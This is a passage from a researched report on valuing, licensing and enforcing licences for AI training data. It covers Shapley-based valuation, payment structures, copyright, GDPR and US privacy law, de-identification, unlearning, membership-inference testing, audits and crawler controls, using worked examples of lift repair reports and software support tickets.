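| A, C, B | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 1 | 6 |
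| C, B, A | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **5.5** | **6** |

A adds 10 in the three orders where it arrives before B and 1 in the other three, so its Shapley value is (10 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 10 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5.5. The three datasets' values add up to 17, which is the whole gain. C gets the largest share, although it would be the worst choice for a buyer who could have only one dataset. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing the gain, and a buyer who already has B would overpay for A at 5.5, because A would add only 1.

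Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied Shapley's formula to machine learning and called the result Data Shapley. They showed that, apart from a constant that sets the scale, it is the only formula that meets three requirements. Data that never changes a model's performance should have no value. Two pieces of data that always contribute equally should have the same value. If performance is the sum of scores on two tasks, a piece of data's value should be the sum of its values for each task.

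In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon, skin and breast cancer. The Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the best predictor in the whole population, but in the Nottingham data, patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age, so training on that data probably made the model worse. The same records could have had a positive value for a different task or model.

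Shapley's rule has a weakness when copying is free. If two sellers offer identical data, each gets half the revenue, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that a seller who lists the same data twice gets two thirds. This also works when datasets only partly overlap. If the seller of A adds a renamed copy, A and the copy get 3.5 points each, which raises the seller's total from 5.5 to 7 and reduces B's share to 4. A marketplace therefore needs either a way to recognise copies or a different rule.

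### Valuing data for large models

An exact calculation needs the model's performance for every combination of datasets. Three datasets have eight combinations, counting the one with no data, but twenty have more than a million, and each combination may require training a new model. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work by adding data in randomly sampled orders and stopping early in each order once more data made little difference. Even so, the method is impractical for dividing a licence fee when the model is a large language model, because it would have to be trained thousands of times.

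*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to value each piece of training data without retraining the model. At each small adjustment during training, the method estimates how much each piece of data in use improved or worsened the model's answers on a test. It then adds up the estimates for each piece, which takes almost no extra computation. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, about 16% of a text collection that people had already filtered received negative values, and removing that part made training faster and the model better. General text contributed most early in training, while text close to the test subject contributed most later.

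Later work has reduced the computation in other ways. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods into approximations that need less computation and scores that need no training. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a second model to estimate the values for new test cases. *Local Shapley* (2026) considers only the training examples relevant to a given prediction. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) covers the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. It trains one model per source and uses those models to estimate the results for combinations of sources, so ten sources need 10 models instead of 1,023. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 random orders on a smaller stand-in model and proposes prices that reflect the measured gain.

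There is also a shortcut for estimating Shapley values in pools with many sources. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that each source's value is then close to a simple product of its size relative to the average, how far its data differs from the rest in a way that helps the model, and a factor that shrinks as the number of sources grows. This last factor becomes about seven times smaller when the pool grows from 100 sources to 1,000. A source whose data resembles the average gets almost nothing. The proof assumes that performance depends on the mix of data and not on the amount, which is a strong assumption for language models.

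The newer methods need little enough computation to be practical, but making them reliable is harder. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) examined choices that the person doing the valuation has to make and that leave the final model unchanged, such as how to score a model trained on only a handful of examples. In a dataset about credit, switching between defensible ways of scoring such a model could change the payout to the median contributor by about five times the average payout. Someone who wanted to favour particular contributors could search for the settings that did so. The test examples also affect the result. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) found that adding noise to them pushed values towards zero, so a buyer who both runs the test and pays according to the result might be able to pay less by adding noise.

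Scores are also a poor guide to which datasets to buy together. Suppose C added 5 points instead of 6. A and B would still score 5.5 each, so a developer who could afford two datasets and chose by score would buy A and B and gain 11 points. Buying A and C would have added 15. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain that choosing by score can be no better than choosing at random because it picks overlapping data. They propose scoring data separately for each test example and giving less credit for improving what the chosen data already covers.

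Many of the low-compute methods for large models try to trace a model's answers back to particular documents, and their results disagree. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared such methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best at all of them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on invented facts, so the documents that supplied each fact were known. TRAK, a leading method, found the right document about 90% of the time when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. Plain keyword search did well throughout.

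Yu and colleagues then changed how the methods weigh individual words, and the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The change is promising, but they tested it mainly on invented facts. Until it works in full training runs, a company whose archive repeats what many other sources contain will have trouble proving that a model learned anything from that archive.

### Ways to pay for a million documents

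Because a dataset's value is so uncertain, the form of payment largely determines who loses if the data is worth less than expected. Suppose a company that services lifts has a million repair reports that a developer wants to use to train an assistant for engineers. Both think the reports are worth roughly £400,000, but neither is sure.

| Form of payment | Terms | What the lift company receives |
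|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | £400,000 for all the reports | £400,000 |
| Per unit | 40p for each report the developer takes | £400,000 for all of them, £120,000 for 300,000 |
| Subscription | £140,000 a year, including new reports | £420,000 over three years, £140,000 if the developer leaves after one |
| Share of revenue | 5% of the assistant's sales for five years | £1 million if sales reach £4 million a year, nothing if it fails |
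| Commissioned data | £80 each for 5,000 new reports | £400,000, less the cost of writing them |

With the flat fee, the developer bears the whole risk that the reports are useless, and the lift company bears the risk that they are worth far more than it thought.

Pricing per report lets the developer skip duplicates and half-finished forms, but only if it can examine the reports before choosing, which brings back the paradox. It also gives the lift company a reason to split long reports in two. Prices vary greatly with the unit, from a few cents for an image to $5,000 for a book in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas' list of deals.

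A subscription protects the developer, who can cancel if the reports disappoint. It protects the lift company less, because the developer may train its model in the first year and then cancel. To guard against this, the company would need to set a minimum term or supply new reports each year that the developer wanted.

A share of revenue can suit a deal in which neither side knows what the data is worth, but it carries risks for the seller. If the assistant has a 40% chance of success, 5% of its sales is worth £400,000 on average, the same as the flat fee. But the lift company would receive nothing in the other 60% of cases, and it has no say in how hard the developer tries. The developer could also give the assistant away to customers who buy its other software, leaving no sales to share. If it trained the assistant on fifty archives, the holders would have to agree on how to divide the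 money, which would raise all the difficulties of Shapley values.

Commissioning new reports avoids the paradox because there are no reports to inspect when the two sides sign. The developer writes the specification, checks the first hundred reports and can stop if they are poor. It pays 200 times as much for each new report as for an old one, but it might ask engineers to explain why they suspected one part and ruled out another, which the old reports rarely mention. The lift company's advantage is its engineers, so a competitor with no archive could bid for the same work.

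Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort actual AI data deals slightly differently, into five pricing mechanisms. Per-unit pricing and commissioning are the same as above. Aggregate licensing, which dominates the large deals, covers flat fees and subscriptions. Under service-based pricing, the buyer pays for work on existing data, such as removing customers' names from the lift reports or labelling each fault. The fifth is the open commons of free public datasets, which limits what sellers can charge. If manufacturers publish their manuals and a regulator publishes accident reports, the developer will pay the lift company only for what its archive adds to them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas don't treat revenue sharing as a separate mechanism, though some of the deals they list include it.

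### Why sellers have no reference price

The lift company can't look up what similar datasets have sold for, as a homeowner can with nearby houses, because companies negotiate most data deals privately, one at a time. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas had to assemble their list of deals from announcements, company filings and press reports. Zhang and Zhu found no public record of prices or quantities in China either, so they estimated what buyers would pay by having AI language models play buyers and sellers and choose among thousands of hypothetical deals.

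Secrecy about prices probably helps frequent buyers most. A developer that has licensed thirty archives knows what price each holder accepted, while the lift company may make only one such deal in its history. If the company guesses low, it licenses its archive for less than the developer would have paid. If it guesses high, the developer goes to another supplier without explaining why.

Sellers without a market price tend to judge offers by what they spent on the data, although that spending doesn't affect how much the data would improve a buyer's model. One of the start-ups that Zhang and Zhu followed wanted images from an online platform, and the platform objected that the offers did not cover what it had already paid to acquire and organise them. If the lift company's engineers spent £5 worth of time on each report, the archive cost £5 million, and an offer of £400,000 looks far too low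 by that measure. But the company has already spent that money, and it got what it paid for when the lifts were repaired.

Grain was also hard to price until the Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades and contracts in the nineteenth century. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see this as a precedent for data. Standard grades worked because one bushel of a given grade was as good as another, so a price agreed by two strangers was useful to everybody else. Lift archives are not interchangeable in this way, and a developer who already has one will pay less for another. Even if the price of every data licence were public, the lift company would know what a developer had paid for someone else's reports, but not how much of the same information that developer already had.

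## Who has the right to license a dataset

A data holder may not have the right to license a dataset, even after agreeing on a price with a buyer. No single property right covers data. Copyright, trade secrets, privacy law and old contracts may all apply to one dataset, and each may entitle different people to object.

A hypothetical company sells accounting software to 3,000 businesses. Over ten years, they have sent it 500,000 support tickets, which are requests for help stored with the replies. An AI developer offers the company £200,000 for a licence to train a customer-service model on the tickets.

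In one support ticket, a bakery's bookkeeper reports that the payroll run has failed, pastes in an error code and attaches a spreadsheet of staff wages. A freelance support agent replies with a passage from the payroll module's manual, which another firm wrote. An employee of the software company then adds an internal note that the bookkeeper will be off with back trouble next week, so colleagues should phone the owner.

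### Copyright and the European database right

The US rule that copyright does not cover facts rests on *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Feist published telephone directories covering a large area. Ten of the eleven telephone companies there licensed their listings to it, but Rural, a small company in Kansas, refused. Feist copied Rural's listings anyway, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that names, towns and numbers are facts, that putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity, and that the work of collecting facts does not earn a copyright.

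The ticket's date and error code are therefore not protected by copyright, but much of the text probably is. The bakery probably owns the copyright in its bookkeeper's message if she wrote more than a few stock phrases. The software company owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs, at least in Britain and the United States, while a freelancer normally keeps the copyright unless a contract transfers it. Someone who sends in a ticket presumably agrees that the company may read, copy and answer it, but that does not mean they agree to let the company license the text to an AI developer. The developer might not need copyright permission in the United States if training counts as fair use, but fair use would resolve only the copyright question.

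Since 1996 the EU has also had a database right, which covers collections of plain facts. A firm that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it for fifteen years. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that money spent on *creating* data does not count toward that investment. British horse racing's governing body had spent about £4 million a year on its database, but it lost to a bookmaker that used its lists of runners because the governing body had drawn up those lists itself. Much by-product data probably fails to qualify for the same reason. Customer support tickets are a harder case, since the customers created the questions and the company created the answers.

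### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law suits by-product data better. It protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can license the data under a confidentiality clause without losing protection. But the bakery's wages may be its own trade secret, and the software company received them in confidence.

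Contracts with customers often decide whether a company can license its support tickets. Standard terms might let the company use tickets to provide and improve its service. Fixing a reported bug fits that wording, and training the company's own support assistant probably does too, but licensing the tickets to an outsider is hard to describe as improving the service. Large customers often insist on their own terms, and a bank's might forbid any disclosure.

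A company's ability to license its records also depends on the software that stores them. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace chat service, to bar outside applications from copying messages out in bulk or using them to train large language models. A company with full rights to its messages may therefore need another way to export them.

For the bakery's ticket, the position looks roughly like this:

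| Part of the ticket | Likely copyright owner | Whom it describes | What the company should do before licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and error code | Nobody | Nobody directly | Keep it |
| Bookkeeper's message | The bakery | The bookkeeper | Get the bakery's permission and remove identifying details, or leave it out |
| Wage spreadsheet | Perhaps nobody | The bakery's staff | Remove it |
| Freelancer's reply | The freelancer, unless a contract transfers it | The bookkeeper and the freelancer | Check the freelancer's contract and remove names |
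| Passage from the manual | The payroll firm | Nobody | Remove it or get a licence |
| Note about back trouble | The software company | The bookkeeper | Remove it |

The note is the only prose whose copyright clearly belongs to the software company. It is also the part that privacy law restricts most, because it concerns someone's health.

### How one missing permission can block a file

Suppose a ticket needs five permissions, and the company has each one for 95% of tickets. If the gaps are independent, it has all five for only about 77% of tickets. The company could license those and drop the rest, as long as it knows which tickets are missing a permission.

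A company often doesn't have the right to license all the data it has collected. Suppose it wants to license ten years of help-desk tickets, but 60 of its 3,000 customers have contracts forbidding disclosure. If every ticket carries a customer number, the company can filter out theirs. But if it changed its help-desk system halfway through those ten years and the 250,000 older tickets lost their customer numbers, any of them might come from one of those 60 customers. The company would have to hold back all the older tickets, even if it has the right to license 98% of them.

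Including a ticket by mistake can be expensive for the buyer, because deleting the ticket does not remove what a model has learned from it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai has deleted both the photos and the models it trained on them, although regulators did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

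Going out of business does not give a company new rights to the data it holds. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, reports on informal talks inside SpaceX about buying customer records from failed companies, and notes that in Europe a failed company cannot sell data it never had a right to.

### Purpose limitation in the European Union

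Privacy law applies to a ticket that relates to an identifiable person, and a work email address is usually enough to identify someone. Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a specific, explicit purpose and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.

To judge compatibility, a company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards it has. The bookkeeper wrote in to get the wages paid. Counting how many people have the same problem is close to that purpose, but licensing her message to an AI developer is not. The rules are more lenient for research and statistics. In an early draft of its proposed reforms, the Council of the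 EU (2026), where national governments negotiate EU law, restated that these uses should not need the case-by-case test if safeguards are in place. Most developers of commercial chatbots would probably struggle to show that their training counts as scientific research.

The company also needs a legal basis for the new use. It could ask for consent or rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people in the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises them to consider what people could reasonably expect, given what the company told them and the setting in which it collected their data. In 2017 the UK's privacy regulator found that London's Royal Free hospital trust had not adequately informed patients before it shared their records with DeepMind, an AI company. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data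 Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an early example of data becoming separated from its permissions.

The software company normally handles files like the wage spreadsheet only on the bakery's instructions, which makes it a processor under the GDPR. A processor has no purposes of its own for the data, so the bakery would have to decide whether to license the spreadsheet.

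These rules may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would state expressly that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, though lawyers have disputed it. People could object to the use of their data. Companies could not deliberately collect sensitive data such as health records for training, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers.

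None of this is law yet, so a company that licenses tickets in Europe still has to meet the existing tests. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text.

Critics disagree about what the change would do. The privacy campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that companies could use decades of old chats and posts with virtually no limits. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) criticized an earlier Council draft for simplifying too little and giving more power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Cornelißen's account falls between the two, since companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the data. For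 the ticket archive, the new article would make the legal basis more secure, but it would not override the bank's contract and does not seem to remove the compatibility test.

### What United States law requires instead

The United States has no general federal equivalent of purpose limitation. Separate federal laws cover areas such as health and credit records, and some states have their own privacy laws. California lets people opt out of the sale of their personal information, and this right covers employees and people who write on behalf of a business.

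For most other data, the right to license depends on what the company promised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and breaking a privacy promise is a standard example. FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a blog post from February of that year, warned that a company may be acting illegally if it starts to share data with third parties, or to use it for AI training, and tells customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes a precedent from two decades earlier, when the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children, with changing its privacy policy without notice so that it could share customers' data.

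The software company can therefore change its terms for future tickets if it tells customers clearly. It collected the old tickets under its earlier promises, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) advises companies to keep new uses of data consistent with the privacy commitments they have already made. If 50,000 tickets arrive each year, the company would need ten years to collect as many under the new terms as its archive holds now, unless it asked customers for permission to license the old tickets.

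The warning does not seem to have deterred many large platforms. Jia and colleagues list Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among those that have changed their terms. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), GitHub, where programmers store code, updated its terms in March 2026 so that it could train AI on individual users' exchanges with its coding assistant unless they opted out. Announcing a change openly and offering an opt-out is different from changing terms quietly, but many users probably don't notice either kind of change.

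The FTC has had new leadership since it published the warning, and it has withdrawn some of its earlier statements on AI. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that at least three posts from the previous chair's time are gone from the agency's website. The post about changing terms does not appear to be one of them, and the FTC's blog still listed it in May 2026. The FTC also set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025, although lawyers at Proskauer note that it still intends to pursue deception.

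The OkCupid case suggests that the FTC intends to enforce privacy promises. In March 2026 the agency alleged that the site had told users it would share their information only in listed circumstances, then passed their photos and locations to an unrelated company in which its founders had invested, without contractual limits on their use. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but they paid no penalty. The main deterrent for a company considering a profitable licence may therefore be damage to its reputation.

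### De-identification and its limits

De-identifying a dataset may let a company license it without these privacy restrictions, because most privacy laws do not cover data that can no longer be linked to a person. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but it does cover pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and someone keeps the key that matches codes to names.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). If the software company sends out coded tickets and keeps the key, a developer that cannot work out who wrote them may not have to follow the GDPR when using them. The software company can look up every code, so it must still follow the GDPR and needs a legal basis for releasing the tickets. The Council's text contains a similar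 rule, and Cornelißen adds that the data would become personal again if the developer passed it to someone who could identify people.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the regulators' guidance on when data counts as anonymous, is a draft that was open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

Removing names from a dataset protects privacy less than most people expect. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode could single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had published without names, and reported in 2008 that eight ratings and their approximate dates would single out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. An attacker still needs outside information to attach a name to the record, such as film reviews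 the same person has posted publicly.

Free text is harder to anonymize than a table because there is no column of identifying details to delete. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

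AI has made this kind of detective work much easier. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments that people had written on Reddit and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The models could still infer such details after a text anonymisation tool had processed the comments, because the tool left in hints and turns of phrase. A correct guess at someone's town does not identify them, but it narrows the search a great deal, and models have improved since.

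The ticket archive is also so large that even accurate cleaning software would leave many names in it. If tickets contain four names on average and the software catches 99% of them, 20,000 names remain. Some tickets identify the writer without a name, for instance when the writer is the only organ builder in a town. Jia and colleagues note that models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a model might give a stranger a telephone number that the software missed.

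The company can reduce the risk by replacing names with invented ones instead of blanks, so that a reader can't easily tell which names are real. It can also delete more details, but those that identify a customer often also explain the problem. For example, a ticket reduced to "the payroll run failed and we fixed it" is safe to license but almost useless for training a model.

### Warranties, indemnities and provenance

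Some gaps in permission will remain after these checks, and the contract determines who pays if one is discovered. The software company might warrant that it has the right to license every ticket. If that proves false, the developer can claim for its loss. The company might go further and give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the developer's costs if someone else, such as the bakery, sues the developer.

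Neither promise supplies a missing permission, and sellers limit both. A company may warrant only that it is not aware of any problem, which gives it a reason not to check. It may also cap its liability at the fee, as Defined.ai does. If the fee is £200,000, a developer that has to scrap a model that cost £5 million to train can recover at most 4% of that cost.

Buyers therefore ask for provenance, which is a record of where the data came from and what permissions are attached to it. For the tickets, this might include the customer terms in force each year, the freelancers' contracts, the privacy notices, a list of excluded customers and a record of what the cleaning software removed. A careful seller can produce most of this from its own files, but a company that has changed its systems or lawyers several times may not be able to.

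Public datasets give some idea of how badly licensing records decay. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% had no stated licence, and over half of the stated licences were wrong. If those figures are right, fewer than 15 in every 100 had a correct stated licence. Most were collections that researchers share for free, so commercial archives may well have better records.

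One objection to making provenance a legal duty is that the information often does not exist. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this argument on Techdirt's *ai training* page against a Californian bill that would require AI developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. He adds that only the largest firms could afford to look for the information. The argument is strong for text from the open web, where a forum post carries no record of who owns it, but weaker for a licensed archive, because the seller knows, or ought to know, where its contents came from.

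### Whether people should have to consent or be paid

A company might satisfy all these rules without asking the bookkeeper or paying the support staff. People disagree about whether that is fair, partly because they have different remedies in mind.

Jia and colleagues argue that the people who produce data should share in the proceeds. Of 73 publicly disclosed AI data deals, they found only six with any mention of sharing revenue with contributors. Only one of those six had a disclosed amount, $2,500, while the disclosed value of the other deals totaled $677.3 million. Reddit had licensed data for $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues fear that people who get nothing will contribute less, and that developers will eventually run short of good data. That seems more plausible for forum posts than for support tickets,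 because people will still need to report software problems.

The usual reply is that each person's share would be tiny. If 40,000 people wrote the tickets and the company gave them the entire £200,000, each would get £5, and finding and paying them might cost more than that. But the size of the share is a poor measure of how much licensing matters to someone whose message mentions a medical condition, and noyb objects to the loss of control, which a payment would not restore.

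Requiring consent would give people that control, but it is poorly suited to training. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and a developer cannot remove one person's message from a finished model. Asking everyone would also shrink the archive, and might skew it if customers with embarrassing problems refused more often. A right to object before training starts is easier to honour than a later withdrawal, provided that people hear about the licence in time.

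An employer has paid its employees for their replies and usually owns the copyright, so it can argue that it owes them nothing more. But the support agents agreed to answer customers, and few can have expected to help train a model that might do their job. EU regulators doubt that employees can consent freely to what an employer asks, because refusing may have consequences, so an individual consent form would not protect them much. A collective agreement with a union or works council seems more promising, since it could cover payment as well as permission. The Council's reform may weaken employees' bargaining position. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the original proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

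## How licence terms are enforced after delivery

A company that has every permission it needs must still rely on the buyer to follow the contract. Suppose the lift company delivers its million repair reports for £400,000, under a licence that lets the developer train one assistant for engineers and bans resale. The developer can copy the file in minutes. If one of its employees passes a copy to another firm, the lift company still has all its reports, so it has no reason to suspect anything.

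Resale is also hard to recognise. A dishonest buyer could mix the reports with those of other lift companies, reword them and sell the result as a new dataset. It could also break the licence without sharing the reports, by using them to train a second model. Users of that model would see that it answered questions about lifts well, but not which data it was trained on.

### Removing data from a trained model

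Deleting the file does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the reports, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Few developers would pay that much to end a £400,000 licence.

Researchers are looking for a cheaper method, called unlearning, that makes a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data while keeping its other abilities. One common approach runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, adjusting each of the model's numbers to make the model worse at predicting that text.

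Unlearning is unreliable so far. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that models that seemed to have forgotten something when asked a single question often recalled it when asked to correct themselves or when the question came in the middle of a conversation. Stronger unlearning held up better, but often because the model's answers had become rigid, not because the knowledge was gone. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) likewise found a gap between scores on standard tests and results when testers tried to extract the information. Further training on harmless text can also revive what a model had apparently lost, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces to sentence structure.

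An AI product may also keep the reports outside the model, for example in a search index. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of the model alone cannot show that the data is gone from such places, or that it will stay gone after the next update. A licence can require the developer to delete its files, but neither side could check a promise to remove the reports' influence from the model. The lift company would do better to treat training as permanent and price the licence accordingly.

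### Detecting whether a model used a dataset

If the lift company suspects that a model was trained on its reports without permission, it can test how well the model predicts their text. Training makes a model better at predicting text it has seen, so a report that the model predicts unusually well may have been in the training data.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular document hardly work. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites an evaluation in which most such tests did barely better than chance. One explanation, given in *Excess Separability* (2026), is that a model sees most documents only about once, and also sees near copies of documents that were not in its training data. Some tests looked better only because of a flawed comparison. If researchers use old articles as examples of training data and new ones as examples of unseen text, a test can score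 well by distinguishing old articles from new ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a study in which simple programs that did not use the model at all beat the best published tests.

Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing a single report. A test that is right about 55% of the time on any one report would be right about 550 times over 1,000 reports, and guessing would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts. But the company needs a fair comparison, which it can arrange before delivery by withholding a random sample of reports. If a model later predicts the delivered reports better than the withheld ones, differences in date or style cannot explain the gap.

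Most of these tests also need the probability the model gives each word, but many commercial services show only the finished answer. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes an alternative that gives the model the opening of a document and measures how closely its continuations match the rest. Even a clear result would not show how the developer got the reports. If the lift company had licensed them to three firms, any of the three might have leaked them.

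### Audits and planted records

An audit clause lets the holder, or an accountant it appoints, inspect the buyer's records and systems. Audits work best for activity that leaves records, such as the sales on which a developer owes a share of revenue, and work badly for a copy on someone's laptop, because nobody will show it to the auditor. A £50,000 audit would also use up an eighth of the lift company's fee.

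Because audits catch so few breaches, the penalty for a breach has to be large to deter one. Suppose the developer could earn £300,000 by secretly selling a copy, and the lift company had a 5% chance of finding out. Damages would have to exceed £6 million to make the sale unprofitable on average. If the contract caps liability at the £400,000 fee, the expected penalty is only £20,000. Some contracts remove the cap for deliberate breaches, but that helps only if the developer can pay the damages.

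Confidentiality clauses reduce the number of people who could leak the data, for instance by naming the staff who may open it. They suit a small dataset that a few analysts study, but are harder to follow when hundreds of engineers work with it.

Planted records can show that someone has copied a dataset. Four fictitious listings in Rural Telephone Service's directory showed that Feist had copied from it, although Rural lost its case. Sellers of mailing lists include some of their own addresses so that they receive unauthorised mailings. If each buyer gets different invented entries, a leaked copy also shows which buyer it came from. The method costs almost nothing, but two buyers who compare their copies can find the differences and delete them.

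Planting false records is less useful for detecting whether data was used to train an AI model. In 2024 researchers at Imperial College London planted invented sentences in books and found that existing tests could not detect them in the trained model even after 100 repetitions. Longer passages repeated more often were easier to detect, but developers usually remove repeated text before training. Planting false records would also be irresponsible in some datasets, since an invented fault in a lift report might mislead an engineer.

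### Access without delivery

A holder can avoid most of these problems by keeping the file and answering buyers' requests through an interface. The buyer's software sends a request and the holder's system returns the answer, so the holder can log each request, charge for it and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the holder has to run a dependable service, and the buyer can still save the answers. A customer limited to 1,000 requests a day, each returning 20 reports, could collect the lift company's whole archive in 50 days. Interfaces suit data that goes out of date quickly, because a saved copy soon loses its value.

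A clean room is a computing environment, controlled by the data holder or a neutral company, where the buyer's program runs on the full records and only approved results come out. OpenSAFELY, a British research platform, works this way with patients' medical records. Researchers write their programs using made-up data, the platform runs them on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

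Results from a clean room can still reveal individual records. Someone allowed to see only totals could ask for the combined wages of all 100 employees of a firm, then for the total without the director, and subtract to find the director's wage. To prevent this, the holder has to check each question against earlier ones or add noise to the answers, which makes them less accurate. A clean room also does little to limit what a model learns. If the developer trains its assistant inside and takes the finished model away, it gets the same permanent benefit as if it had received the file, though it cannot resell the reports.

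A more ambitious approach would let a data owner grant or refuse permission each time someone uses a model. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, shows how part of this could work. Each data holder trains its own module on its own computers, starting from a shared public model, and hands over the module instead of the data. Whoever runs the combined model can include or leave out any module without retraining the rest, so the lift company's permission could then expire on a fixed date.

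But the module is a file, so the operator could copy it or keep using it after the licence ended. The lift company could run the module on its own computers, so that no answer could draw on it without the company's cooperation. This would be slower and would need equipment that most data holders do not have. The leading commercial chatbots do not appear to be built like this. Live access already gives owners a simpler way to refuse individual uses.

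### Signals and charges on the open web

A public website shows its pages to anyone who asks, so it has to control copying in other ways. It can start by asking automated visitors to follow the instructions in robots.txt, a text file at the site's root address that sites have used since 1994 (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). A site can tell GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from every page while admitting OAI-SearchBot, which supplies ChatGPT's search results. Cloudflare (2025), a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of websites, added signals that let a site say yes or no separately to search, AI input and AI training.

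A website can state its terms using Really Simple Licensing, a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025. The standard adds a line to robots.txt that points to a second file, which lists the permitted uses and the price. The price may be a subscription, a fee for each page crawled, or a fee each time an AI product uses the content in an answer. Crawlers can read the file without a person having to negotiate.

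Neither file stops a crawler that ignores it, so the last step is to refuse the request itself. Many sites leave this to a network company that stands between them and their visitors. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. A crawler identifies itself and asks for a page.
2. Cloudflare checks whether the site's owner has chosen to admit that crawler, charge it or block it.
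3. If the owner charges, Cloudflare replies with a standard web code, 402, which means "Payment Required".
4. The crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, and receives the page.
5. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator on the site's behalf.

This is much stronger than a request, but it works only on crawlers Cloudflare can recognise. Digiday reports that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors.

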